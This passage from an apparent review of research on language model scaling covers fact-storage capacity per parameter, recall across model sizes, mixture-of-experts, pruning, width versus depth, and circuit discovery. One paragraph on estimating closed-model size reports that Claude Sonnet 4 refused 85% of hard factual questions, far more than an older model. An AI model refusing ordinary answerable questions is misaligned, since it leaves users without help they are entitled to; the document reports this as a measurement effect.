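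| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.33 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The widths are averages over three random seeds. The embedding table holds the vector the model first uses to represent each token. In this experiment, each person, place and relation has its own token.

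The smallest width grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts. On the fitted curve, doubling a large set of facts adds only about 1.9 to the width. Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width. This conclusion depends on the largest datasets, because with up to 6,240 facts their statistical test could not rule out a power law. Even under the power law they fitted, which has an exponent of 0.259, the number of parameters outside the embedding table would grow only with about the square root of the number of facts.

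The exponential result leaves out the embedding table, which gains a row with every new entity. When every parameter is counted, the relation is linear again, and capacity levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li. The facts in the largest dataset contain about 700,000 bits, but the model's 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most 148,000 bits, even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must therefore be in the table.

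A further experiment supports this conclusion. It kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the model needed a width of only 6. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table had far fewer rows, and the model needed a width of 45. By the paper's formula, the first model had about 500 parameters outside the table and the second had about 25,000. When all parameters are counted, the first stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8. When the table was too small to hold the facts, the rest of the model had to grow to store them.

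Ordinary language models are more like the second case than the first, because they have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so a newly learned person or place doesn't add its own row of parameters. The study therefore doesn't show that a large language model could store exponentially more facts by becoming a little wider, and the team acknowledge that they did not test a table of fixed size.

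The experiment shows that models don't have to store facts in feed-forward layers. As Basareh and colleagues note, Nichani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Where a trained model stores its facts may depend on which parts have spare capacity.

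### Why the estimates differ

The evidence that tuning matters is strong. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew as the number of facts raised to a power of about 1.5. Their full search also tuned weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and how the learning rate fell during training. Random batches caused sudden jumps in the loss, which made the necessary width look larger than it was. Training time also rose steeply as the model's width approached the smallest that could work.

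The restricted search may still be closer to how developers train large models. They can't fit a web-sized text collection into every batch, and most rare facts come up in training far fewer than 40,000 times. The shorter runs are a better guide to how much a model will learn in practice than the longer runs, which measure how much the parameters can hold.

Training length alone doesn't explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits, since Basareh and colleagues trained longest and still measured about 2.2. Part of the gap may arise because they required the model to recall every fact, so a model that missed one in 10,000 failed. A model that knew only 95% of a larger dataset might store more bits in total. The studies also used different training data: Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies, which required a model to learn how sentences express facts, while Morris and colleagues used random sequences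 with no language.

How much a model can store per parameter also depends on its design. In a repeat of the experiment with the OLMo-3 design, a width of 6 was enough to store 6,240 facts, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14.33. If the OLMo-3 version uses one embedding table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 version does, it stored more than 5 bits per parameter; if it uses two separate tables, it stored about 2.7. A range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable working estimate for well-trained models, but not a constant.

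Facts that follow from other facts take less room to store. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, so if A was B's sibling, B was also A's. In another, a third of the facts followed from pairs of others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, both datasets fit in narrower models than random facts did. This advantage disappeared when tuning was restricted to a shorter search, so the restriction had hidden the models' ability to use the structure as well as some of their capacity.

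### Recall in models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Capacity experiments use tiny models and invented facts, but Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested finished models on real facts. They asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and whether its title, authors, year and other details were right, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. Each reference's score is the product of these two results, and is 1 if the reference is real, relevant and correct in every detail.

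In the main analysis, which covers 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the average score rose with the logarithm of model size. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.) Size accounted for 79% of the variation between the models' averages (R² = 0.794). For single topics, the best fit was an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

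Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text, which the researchers could not see. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing rural school dropout (32 works) |
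|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the predicted score as much as doubling the model's size. In the quantization model, by contrast, a skill that occurs a tenth as often needs about 8.4 times the parameters. One reason for the difference may be that S counts works, not repetitions of the same fact. If there were ten times as many papers on climate change, the model would mostly have new papers to remember, and each older paper would be mentioned only somewhat more often.

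The formula explains 60% of the variation between individual combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds nearly 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. The Llama models did better than expected for their size, and the Gemma and Qwen models did worse. Two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23.

Frequency also seems to affect which references models recall correctly. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Larger models seem to recall less famous papers in addition to the ones that small models recall. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which the service could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the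 same book with different years.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve through overlap between stored facts. A frequent fact leaves a strong signal, and other facts that share the same directions add noise. A larger model has more directions, so the noise is weaker and rarer facts become recognisable. The data fit this account but don't rule out others. Larger models would also recall rarer papers if size simply limited how many facts a model could store and models stored the most frequent facts first.

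The study is also limited to one kind of fact, one prompt and English. It did not vary the training text, so frequency could be a sign of something else, such as how well established a field is. Smith co-founded the company whose service checked the references, so the other four team members compared the service with human judgements without him. The service agreed with the human raters in 94.4% of cases, and all the disagreements concerned real papers that it had failed to confirm.

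The formula also makes extreme forecasts for rare topics. Smith and colleagues calculate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the topic with 32 works. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far beyond the tested range, so we can conclude only that making a model larger is an inefficient way for it to learn rare facts. It's more practical to give the model a document that contains the fact.

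### How often a particular fact appears

How often a topic appears in the training data only roughly indicates how often a particular fact about it appears. Li's probes include 557 questions about entities in Wikidata, such as bridges, journals and universities. For obscure entities, models were about as good at giving the founding year as the name, with average scores of 0.26 for years and 0.30 for names. For prominent ones, the scores were 0.47 for years and 0.73 for names. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few of them include its opening date.

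Models did well on the founding years of journals, better than the journals' prominence would suggest, and badly on those of towns. Li suggests that citations and bibliographies repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Across 78 questions with data on page views, recall had a correlation of 0.77 with page views, higher than its correlation with the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the entity. These are also correlations, but they fit the idea that each fact itself has to appear often enough.

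### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models separate two measures of size, total parameters and the parameters active for each token. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. A model might have 600 billion total parameters but use only 37 billion for each token. If the experts store facts, total parameters should determine how many facts the model can store, because recalling a fact requires only the expert that stores it. Active parameters should matter more for tasks that require a lot of computation on the same token.

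Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation. For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%. Letting models reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average, as expected if models have to store these facts and cannot work them out.

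The 91% probably overstates how well size predicts factual knowledge in general. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models of increasing size. Each tier held the questions that its reference model answered correctly and the next smaller one did not. Li also dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection favours questions on which size helps. SimpleQA, an existing test of factual knowledge, gave a similar figure of 90% without that selection, but for only ten models.

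In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) add that the contrast between 67% and 41% exaggerates the difference. (They analysed an earlier version of the study, in which the figures were 79% and 51%.) Most of the models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for active parameter count to explain much variation, even if it matters. They found that typical predictions of model size were off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. They still accept the study's conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters scored like a dense model of that size and not like one with 37 billion.

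Smith and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models followed the general trend when plotted by total parameters, with an R² of 0.712 for 28 models, but scored somewhat below dense models with the same total. One possible reason is that they store less per parameter. Benjamin and Lawrence cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 1.4 bits per parameter for mixture-of-experts models, compared with 2 for dense ones. At those rates, a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters would store as much as a dense model with 420 billion, which is still more than ten times what the 37 billion active parameters could store on their own.

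Comparing finished models cannot show how experts affect other abilities, because the models also differ in training text and later tuning. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) and Nakamura and colleagues (2025) study this more directly, and both conclude that adding experts helps memorisation more than reasoning. The largest gains from adding experts should therefore be on questions about rare facts.

Newer models have not become better at storing facts for their size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that release date had no significant effect on the score after accounting for size. Benjamin and Lawrence found the same in several other versions of the analysis. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a given size. Better training seems to let a small model reason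 like an older large one, but not know as much.

### Guessing the size of closed models

If size predicts factual knowledge, a knowledge test might reveal the size of a model whose developer keeps it secret. Li used the fitted line to estimate size from test scores. In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the claim spread widely.

Small errors in the score produce large errors in the estimated size. When a tenfold increase in size adds 16 points, a 10-point difference in the score changes the estimate by a factor of more than four. Benjamin and Lawrence found two problems large enough to matter.

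The first was in the scoring. The original version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess often, so their average on hard questions fell below zero. According to the paper, such averages stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This increased the scores of models below 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to about 0.05, while the scores of models above 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The line through the open models became much flatter, so it has to extend much further before it reaches the score of a strong closed model.

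Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about researchers who share a name with others in computer science. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters. They present this as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

In a reply posted with *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li agreed. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the choice of calibration models, and wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. The calibration set has only two clearly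 very large models, at about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so the true uncertainty is larger still.

Refusals also cause errors in the size estimates, because a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier of difficulty, the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. The difference in scores probably reflects how Anthropic trained the models to respond to uncertainty more than how many facts they hold. For models that refuse often, the estimated size is at best a lower limit.

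These objections concern the estimates for closed models. When Benjamin and Lawrence checked the relation between size and recall in open models, they still found it, although its measured strength varied with the scoring.

### Removing weights

Removing parameters from a trained model shows which abilities depend on having many of them. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* by pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. Their main method, SparseGPT, works one layer at a time. It removes the weights that least affect the layer's output on a small sample of text, then adjusts the rest to compensate.

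The study compared recalling facts with in-context learning, which means using information or examples in the prompt. To test recall, it asked models questions without supporting text. Other questions came with a passage that contained the answer. Because a model could ignore the passage and answer from memory, a third set used passages that contradicted the real answer, and the model had to answer from the passage. Another task gave the model examples of inputs sorted into classes by a simple mathematical rule, and the model had to classify a new input by the same rule.

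The table shows how much the researchers could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. They tested two models from Meta's OPT family and two from its LLaMA family, with 13 billion to 33 billion parameters.

| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
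| NaturalQuestions, with passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
| DissentQA, passage contradicts the facts | Passage | 70% |
| Sorting inputs by a linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |

Recalling facts needed the most weights, and models tolerated more pruning when the prompt supplied more of the answer. The highest tolerance may partly reflect lost memories, because a model that has forgotten a fact has less reason to ignore a passage that contradicts it.

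The pruning method may also remove facts disproportionately, because it protects weights that matter for a small sample of text, and most rare facts won't come up in that sample. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared separately trained models of different sizes and found the same pattern. A size reduction of more than 30% clearly hurt recall, while one of 60% to 70%, roughly the step from a 33-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one, largely preserved in-context learning. Because the two sets of results agree, pruning alone is unlikely to have caused the difference.

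The researchers pruned attention and feed-forward weights alike, so the experiment doesn't show that facts are stored in feed-forward layers. It also doesn't show that 30% of the weights held no information, because a model can lose some precision in every stored fact and still answer correctly until the errors grow large enough to change the answer. The models are also several years old and small by current standards. In practice, a smaller model can answer many questions nearly as well as a larger one if the prompt includes the relevant document.

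Pruning by amount does not distinguish weights by what they are used for. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate weights used for memorisation from those used for reasoning. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many different texts rely on has high curvature on average over the training data. A direction used for only one memorised passage has high curvature on that passage but adds little to the average. By removing directions with low average curvature, they could suppress memorised text while keeping more widely used abilities.

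Fact recall and arithmetic got worse, while logical reasoning and answering questions from information in the prompt declined much less. The drop in arithmetic suggests that language models do sums partly with narrow, specialised directions in their weights, much as they store facts. Pruning and curvature therefore do not divide abilities into knowledge and reasoning the way people usually do. A word problem may need general reasoning to set up the calculation and specialised weights to carry it out, so a smaller model could set up the calculation correctly but get the arithmetic wrong.

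## What width and depth each add

Pruning shows how many weights an ability needs, but models with the same number of weights can have very different shapes. A standard transformer with width w and ℓ layers has about 12w²ℓ parameters, not counting token embeddings. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and one with 64 layers of width 2,896 both have about 6.4 billion.

The wider model has a longer running vector, which gives each layer more room to represent features of the text. The deeper model has twice as many processing steps. A layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the vector, so extra layers allow longer chains of dependent operations before the model predicts a token. The aggregate law predicts the same loss for both models.

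### More features than dimensions

Suppose a model represents each feature as a direction and reads the feature by measuring how far the running vector extends in that direction. In two dimensions, two features can lie at right angles, so neither affects the other's reading. Adding a third forces some overlap, which is spread most evenly when the three directions are 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the second then reads −0.5 instead of 0. The model can discard negative readings, but that doesn't help when the first two features are both present at strength 1, because each then reads 0.5 instead of 1.

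This is superposition, and it works best when few features are present at once. It also becomes cheaper with more dimensions. If n directions share w dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(n − w) / (w(n − 1))

which approaches 1/w when n is much larger than w. Directions that all overlap equally can reach this limit, but w dimensions have room for at most w(w + 1)/2 of them. A few small cases achieve that maximum:

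| Dimensions | Directions | Overlap | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 28 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 23 | 276 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

At a width of 4,096, the squared overlap would be about 0.00024, and there could be at most 8.4 million directions.

### Why loss might fall as one over width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that this geometry explains much of the benefit of size. They trained a small network to compress a long list of features, most of them absent, into w numbers and then reconstruct the list. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay makes the network drop rare features, while a reversed version pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network keeps nearly all the features.

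With weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. If a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, with α above 1, the loss falls as w^(−(α−1)). This is the quantization model's result in different notation. With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap between features. The error in a reading is proportional to the overlap, and the loss is proportional to the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/w. The loss fell at this rate whether feature frequencies declined as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

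The result does not hold when frequencies are very uneven. Once α exceeded about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/w, at a rate that depended on α. The team observed this pattern but did not derive it. Rare features also had shorter vectors and larger overlaps than common ones, so they are harder to read out even from a network that represents every feature.

The effect of extra width on individual tasks should depend on how strong superposition is. Under weak superposition, extra width adds features the model lacked, as in the linear network Huang and colleagues used to study rare tasks. Under strong superposition, extra width makes existing features easier to read, so many tasks should improve a little at once.

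To see which regime describes real models, Liu, Liu and Gore examined the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/w, and token frequencies had an α close to 1, within the range where the theory predicts 1/w. In their fits to the loss on four text collections, the part due to size fell as 1/w^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published law for the Chinchilla models.

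The overlap measurement is weak evidence on its own, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/w. The loss exponents are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of width. Parameter counts in the Chinchilla models grew as w^2.52 but would have grown no faster than w² at fixed depth, so the larger models were deeper as well as wider. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth fell at a similar rate.

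### Loss and the number of layers

A second paper with the same lead author tried to separate the two effects. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the size term of the aggregate law with one term for width and one for depth:

L = L0 + A/w^a + E/ℓ^e + B/D^b

The fit used 203 of the Chinchilla training runs and excluded the 40 with the highest loss, because most of these did not follow the same trend. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. At a depth exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the loss due to limited depth.

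The depth exponent is much less certain than the width exponent. Resampling the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, but another estimate of the same uncertainty was 15 times as large, and the two should be closer. The narrow spread may reflect how the optimiser searched more than how well the data determine the exponent.

If both exponents are 1, they also explain the size exponent in the Chinchilla law. The best width and depth for a given number of parameters, N, then grow in proportion to each other. Doubling both multiplies N by eight and halves both loss terms, so the loss due to size falls as N^(−1/3). The corrected Chinchilla fit gives a similar exponent, 0.348. This is encouraging, but the Domino team's simulation of overlapping skills also gave about 0.34, so we can't tell from the exponent which explanation is right.

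### Layers that average out errors

Depth could reduce loss in several ways. Each layer might build a new level of abstraction on the one below. Layers might instead take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer, or each might make its own imperfect attempt at the same correction. In the last case, called ensemble averaging, the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their average over ℓ layers has a typical size proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss due to this averaged error falls as 1/ℓ.

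To find out which description fits, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured how far each layer turned the running vector in Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT models. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, while the middle layers each turned it much less, by similar amounts. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors for the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, so the vector did not move along a smooth path.

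The researchers then trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When all 128 layers were identical, so that the vector moved smoothly, the depth exponent rose from near 1 early in training to 3 once the networks converged. When the 128 layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1 and the internal changes looked like those in the language models.

These measurements show the size and direction of the changes, but not what the layers compute. Layers could also form groups that perform different functions, with averaging inside each group. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted "Seattle". Adding layers to each group could produce the same average trend. The trend would also hide a small set of tokens that need a long chain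 of steps.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why layers might act alike. They gave a simplified transformer a list of labeled inputs, followed by a new input. The easy task was to find the matching input and copy its label. The harder task was to average the labels of the two most similar inputs. They compared linear attention, which uses raw match scores as weights, with the usual softmax attention, which exponentiates the scores so that most of the weight can go to the best matches.

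One layer of softmax attention solved the easy task completely. On the harder task, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, while softmax attention kept improving, with a loss close to a floor plus a term proportional to 1/ℓ. The exponent was near 1 for every data distribution tested. For an average of ℓ predictions, the loss is exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. Averaging can't remove errors that the layers share, so C sets the floor. A and C themselves settled to constants as the model got deeper, which left the 1/ℓ term to describe the improvement.

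However, this model makes averaging almost unavoidable. Its layers all read the same unchanged inputs, and its output is the average of their predictions, so no layer can build on another's output. The team saw similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling when they relaxed these restrictions, but they did not test full language models or natural text. The experiment shows that softmax attention can produce inverse-depth scaling, but not whether it causes the trend in the Chinchilla data.

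### Tasks that benefit from depth

Averaging would help every task with error left to remove. A task with several dependent steps might require depth rather than just benefit from it, because a shallow model could have too few layers to reach the answer.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested this on synthetic grade-school maths problems, using models with 4 to 20 layers at two overall sizes. A 4-layer model with a width of 1,920 did badly, while a 20-layer model with a width of 576 did very well. By the 12w²ℓ rule, the deeper model had about 80 million parameters and the shallower one about 177 million, so the advantage can't have come from total size. Training models to write out their planning steps reduced the depth they needed, since a model can read its earlier tokens and continue from there. According to the paper, maths reasoning is a tiny fraction of ordinary training text,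 so such a difference could easily fail to show up in average loss.

Width can sometimes make up for missing layers. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a 4-layer transformer with a width of 128 learned to carry out three steps in sequence, but its success rate was 11.9% in a condition that required it to combine steps in parallel. The paper suggests that a model needs to be much wider to handle more steps than its layers allow in sequence.

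Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) made the most careful comparison at a fixed parameter count in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They trained models with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters on natural language. To add layers without adding parameters, they made the feed-forward layers narrower and kept the width of the running vector the same. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that require combining familiar pieces in new ways. In one task, a model translates sentences into a formal notation and must handle "hedgehog" as the object of a verb after seeing it only as a subject.

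Deeper models generalised better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers:

| Task | Depth at which gains levelled off |
|---|---|
| COGS, sentences into formal notation | 4 to 6 layers |
| COGS with simpler notation | 2 to 4 layers |
| GeoQuery, questions into database queries | 2 to 4 layers |
| Active sentences into passive ones | No consistent threshold |

Greater depth helped models mainly with familiar words in new positions. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Having many layers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns a rule it can apply repeatedly.

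Deeper models also predicted ordinary text better, which could have explained their advantage. Petty and colleagues therefore fine-tuned saved versions that had reached the same loss on ordinary text. Among the 134-million-parameter models, greater depth still improved generalisation on COGS up to about six layers, although the researchers ran each condition only once. Depth seems to help on this task beyond lowering average loss. However, each layer had the same amount of attention, so deeper models had more in total, which may have helped too.

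### Whether trained models use their extra layers for new steps

A model with enough layers for a long calculation may not learn to use them for one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for evidence of this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, layers in the second half changed the running vector much less than those in the first half. When the researchers skipped a late layer, the following layers behaved almost as before and predictions for later tokens hardly changed, but the prediction for the current token got worse. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token, without producing intermediate results that other layers can use.

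They also calculated a depth score, which rises when later layers have more influence. It didn't rise for questions with more steps or for harder maths problems. They then trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model. They interpret the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one that takes finer steps.

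The linear maps are less conclusive than the skipping experiments, because a layer can resemble its counterpart in a smaller model overall and still contain new computation in the part that the map fails to predict. Csordás and colleagues also found that depth predicted benchmark performance among 132 open models even after they controlled for other measures of scale. Their summary of earlier work wrongly states that Petty and colleagues found no benefit of depth for compositional generalisation.

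Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern across Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The number of effective layers rose with model size, but their share of all layers stayed about the same. Neither harder problems nor training for long written reasoning increased that share. The result is consistent with models getting better at reasoning by writing more steps, without doing deeper computation for each token.

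Both studies averaged over answers of several tokens, which may hide a difference at the one token where the hard step happens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that in answers to factual questions, the first token required more depth than the rest. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this averaging by using questions with one-token answers. Each question described a family through a chain of 2 to 10 relationships and asked how two members were related.

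Researchers tested pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters and tried to read an answer from the running vector after each layer. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answers to short chains of relationships began to appear several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they were poor at the task and may not have been doing the calculation. In a second test, the researchers changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer returned. With longer chains, models generally used more layers to combine information from different words.

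The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the training was not also designed to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama on maths mostly did not have this effect. A transformer can therefore learn to use its depth for multi-step work, but training on ordinary text may do little to encourage this.

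The importance of late layers also depends on the test. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, but maths performance was much more sensitive, according to Csordás and colleagues. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that which layers appear important depends on the task, the scoring method and the model, so a general benchmark score is not enough to show that a layer is useless.

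### Separating shape from size

Released model families are a poor way to measure the separate effects of width and depth, because developers usually increase both. In the Chinchilla models, depth (ℓ) grew roughly as w^0.67, where w is width. If loss falls as 1/ℓ, a plot of loss against width will include a depth effect that falls as w^(−0.67). Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues used the Chinchilla runs because most open families have too few combinations of width and depth to fit both terms, but width and depth are closely linked even in those runs. The largest models may follow a different pattern, as Liu, Liu and Gore note that growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to have come mostly from depth, and they expect the limits of depth to matter more in that range.

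Training models of equal size but different shapes avoids this problem, but a learning rate that suits one shape may not suit the other. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) trained the pair of shapes described at the start of this section. Each model had about 7 billion parameters in total. The 32-layer model reached a loss of 2.298 and the 64-layer model 2.417. The paper concludes that width should grow much faster than depth, and that the extra parameters in the deep model were not learning.

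The gap looks too large for shape alone to explain. If the loss due to width falls as 1/w, narrowing the model by a factor of 1.41 raises that loss by 41%. Even if the extra layers brought no benefit, the loss due to width would have to start at about 0.29 to account for the increase of 0.119. The corrected Chinchilla fit puts the whole size term of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 0.18. The two studies used different text, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the deep model trained badly. One possible cause, which *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* cites from Sun and colleagues, is that the variance of the running vector can grow so much in deep models that later layers become ineffective. If so, a better training method might recover some of the lost performance without changing the model's shape.

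## Attention heads and circuits across model sizes

Larger models usually have more attention heads as well as more layers. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters has 48 heads, the one with 6.9 billion has 1,024, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, has 5,120. The extra heads could carry out computations that small models lack, or they could share computations that small models already perform. To find out which, researchers look for the circuit that performs a task in models of several sizes and compare them.

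### How researchers find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers start with a task that has a clear right answer. In indirect object identification, for example, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". They score the model by subtracting its logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John".

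Researchers then treat the model as a graph. Each attention head or feed-forward layer is a node, and an edge connects it to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream. To see which components matter, they use activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every component's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with a different answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".
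3. Repeat one of these runs, but replace one component's output with its output from the other run.

If replacing a component's output with the corrupted version lowers the score on the original sentence, the model needed that component's normal output. The original output is enough to restore the answer if inserting it into the corrupted run brings "Mary" back.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated method called ACDC, which applies this test to single edges. It starts with the whole graph and removes edge e if

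KL(full model ‖ circuit without e) < τ

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model's output less closely. Because a model can have tens of thousands of edges, researchers use faster methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients.

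Researchers check the reduced set by corrupting everything outside it. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning it can produce the behaviour by itself. They can also corrupt the circuit and leave the rest intact, which shows whether the behaviour depends on the circuit.

### Testing whether a circuit explains a gain

If a circuit explains why an ability improves with model size, it should be weak or absent in the small model, strengthen as scores rise in models of intermediate size, and be necessary for the ability in the large model. The evidence is even stronger if adding the circuit to the small model also gives it the ability.

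### Induction heads and the step from one layer to two

The best-known circuit continues a repeated pattern. Suppose that a text mentions "Zora Quill" and later contains "Zora" again, and that each name is one token. The model can predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Quill" brings in information about the token before it. The vector there now represents both "Quill" and the fact that "Zora" came before it.
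2. In a later layer, at the second "Zora", an induction head compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. "Quill" is the best match, so its position gets most of the head's attention weight.
3. The head copies information about "Quill" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

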